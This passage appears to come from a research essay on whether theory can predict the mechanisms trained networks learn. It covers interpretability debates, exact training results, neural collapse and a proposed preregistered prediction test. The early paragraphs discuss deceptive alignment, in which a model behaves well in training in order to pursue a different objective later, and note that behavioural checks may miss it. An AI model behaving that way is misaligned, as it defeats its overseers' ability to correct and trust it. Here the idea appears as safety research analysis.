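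Hubinger and colleagues argued that a search procedure can cope with more varied situations than a stock of fixed responses and may be more compact, so training on difficult and varied tasks could favour it. Because training only rewards performance, the model's internal objective could differ from the one its developers trained it on, as long as both led to good performance in training. They also described deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because that helps it pursue a different objective later. They presented these as possibilities to investigate and did not claim that every capable model would contain such a search procedure.

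The record of surprises doesn't refute this argument, because theorists can overlook many mechanisms and still be right about one they predict. Their failure to foresee attention sinks is therefore a poor reason to distrust them about internal search, where the worry is that they may have predicted a mechanism that doesn't exist.

The steps of the argument also differ in strength. The claim that several objectives can fit the same training behaviour needs very little evidence. Suppose a delivery robot trains only on streets where the correct house is the one with a blue door. It would earn the same rewards whether it learned to go to the right address or to the blue door, and we can know this without examining the model's internals.

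The claim that training will produce a search is much weaker, because it infers what a model will contain from what would be useful. Attention sinks show why that inference needs care, because they are only one of several ways for a head to do nothing, and the model's design affects which one training finds. Similarly, a model that needs to handle varied situations might use search, a large collection of learned shortcuts, or both. The objective a search would pursue is a detail, and reasoning from first principles was least accurate about details in all five cases.

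Misses matter more for arguments that a model is safe. Someone might list every dangerous mechanism that theory gives a reason to expect, check that a model has none of them, and conclude that it has no dangerous mechanisms. The five surprises count against that last step, because such a list would have left out all of them. They don't justify relying only on watching what the model does, either. Barez and colleagues warn that standard behavioural safety measures don't reliably deal with failures such as deceptive alignment.

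### The case for looking and the case for theory

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into theory and how much into examining trained networks. The dispute is hard to follow because they use the same terms differently. Simon and colleagues use "bottom-up" for theory that starts from first-principles mathematics and "top-down" for theory that starts from observations, the reverse of the usage here. Critics of mechanistic interpretability use "top-down" in a third sense, for work that starts with patterns of activity across many neurons. Such work also depends on looking inside a trained network.

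Olah and colleagues want interpretability to be a natural science that studies a network much as biologists study an organism. They argue that claims about a small circuit are falsifiable, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. They also used their account of how the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 work to set all the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

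Researchers studying image networks said one might expect curve detectors in advance, but they had not anticipated high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond to fine texture on one side of their field of view and smooth texture on the other. Once found, these were easy to understand, since a sharp object in front of a blurred background produces this pattern at its edge. The researchers found the detectors in four different image networks. The unexpected discovery also led to a prediction about another system, when some neuroscientists suggested looking for the same detectors in the brain.

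Olah and colleagues had also expected the connections between neurons to be messy and were surprised by how orderly they were. Researchers can therefore expect too little structure. But claims about small circuits cover very little of what a model does, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge, and their evidence that the same circuits form in different models was anecdotal.

Simon and colleagues expect first-principles theory to become much more powerful, and they have some exact results to point to. The simplest concerns a network with two weights that computes $w_2 w_1 x$. If training moves the weights in infinitely small steps down the gradient, then

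$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = -g\,w_2, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = -g\,w_1$$

where $g$ depends on the data and the error but is the same in both equations. It follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(w_1^2 - w_2^2\right) = -2g\,w_1w_2 + 2g\,w_1w_2 = 0$$

The difference between the squares of the two weights never changes during training, whatever the data. Suppose the weights start at 0.1 and 0.3 and the task requires their product to be 2. The difference stays at $-0.08$, so we can calculate without running the training that the weights must end at about 1.400 and 1.428. Larger networks have similar conserved quantities, although ordinary training with finite steps conserves them only approximately.

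For larger networks, such results limit where training can end but don't determine what each part will do. Simon and colleagues don't regard this as a failure. They write that their theory should not aim to describe everything, and compare a theory that did to a map the size of the world. They want accurate predictions of aggregate quantities, so even a complete success could leave most individual heads and neurons unpredicted.

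Observation has often come before theory, even for aggregate quantities. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described a pattern they called neural collapse. Late in training, the examples of each class cluster tightly around their average in an image classifier's last hidden layer, and the class averages spread out as evenly as possible. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle. A year later, Zhu and colleagues explained this as the arrangement that minimises the usual classification loss with a little weight decay. The ingredients for this explanation had been available all along, but here too, nobody had combined them to predict the pattern.

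In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that examining a model's components will ever prove useful. They compare AI models to weather systems, which meteorologists don't try to predict molecule by molecule. They also doubt that anyone could compress the workings of a model that takes up terabytes into an explanation short enough to understand, at least without losing the unusual cases where the risks often lie.

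Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with several disappointing results. A popular method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same result when researchers randomised layers of the network. DeepMind researchers spent months on a circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders detected harmful requests less well than a simple baseline. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study and control representations spread over many neurons, and they point out that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers.

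The five surprises give this view some support. Because of self-repair, the effect of removing one component is a poor guide to what that component does. Polysemantic neurons can't each be given one neat label. Knowing about attention sinks became useful only when engineers ran into a memory problem.

The claim that returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is too strong, because some findings about very small parts of a model have been useful, such as the few tokens that a cache has to keep and the vocabulary entries that cause failures. The argument about compression is also less damaging than it looks, because an explanation of one mechanism can be short without replacing the model, much as a doctor can explain a heart valve without explaining the whole body. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) writes that the number of success stories is rising fast,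 but also describes a field accustomed to scepticism and dismissal.

Sharkey and colleagues argue that reverse engineering is necessary because people and networks solve problems differently. Their standard for understanding is demanding. Researchers must be able to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. They concede that the field still has far to go and, in particular, that current methods for splitting a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. A team could therefore examine a network carefully and still divide it in a way that hides its mechanisms.

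These positions differ more on what is worth knowing than on the facts. Hendrycks and Hiscott want to control a model's overall behaviour, and Simon and colleagues want laws for aggregate quantities. Neither goal requires a complete list of mechanisms. Arguing that a model contains no hidden danger comes much closer to requiring a complete list, which neither theory nor current methods of inspecting models can provide.

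### What a fair test would need

The cleanest way to measure what reasoning from first principles misses is to have theorists record their predictions before anyone examines the model's internals. They would receive the architecture, the objective, a description of the data and the training settings, but no trained weights. They would then submit a dated list of the mechanisms they expected, with a probability for each.

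Every prediction would need a measurement and a threshold, such as "Averaged over all heads, no single token will receive more than 20% of the attention." A prediction like "The model will find a way to ignore irrelevant tokens" is too vague to be proved wrong. The organisers could score each probability $q$ by its squared distance from the outcome, $(q - o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. A theorist who says 90% scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so this rule penalises false confidence heavily. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

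Scoring the predictions would measure false alarms. To measure misses, a separate team would have to inventory the trained model's mechanisms without seeing the list of predictions. Judges would then match the inventory to the list, using a level of detail and a weighting agreed beforehand. Otherwise the result could vary as much as it did in the tally. If the inventory contained 60 mechanisms and half had been predicted, the 95% range for the true share predicted would be about 37% to 63%, provided the inventory was close to a random sample.

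The team's inventory wouldn't be a random sample of the model's mechanisms, because the team could list only what its methods detect. The organisers could estimate how much the team misses by including a network with planted mechanisms. If the team found only six of ten planted mechanisms, its inventory of the real model would probably be incomplete too. Sharkey and colleagues recommend such "model organisms" for validating hypotheses about what a network's components do.

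The choice of model matters just as much. Anyone who predicts today that a standard language model will have an attention sink is remembering earlier models, not reasoning from first principles. Simon and colleagues review evidence that different networks often learn similar representations, and that the similarity increases as networks get larger and better, although the result depends on how researchers measure similarity. A forecaster who copied the last model's inventory might therefore do very well. To measure what reasoning from first principles adds, the organisers should include such a forecaster for comparison and use a model with an unfamiliar architecture or kind of data.

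The belief-state experiments came close to completing half of this test, because Shai and colleagues made a precise prediction that could have failed. But they did not measure what their reasoning missed, such as the second fractal that Piotrowski and colleagues found.
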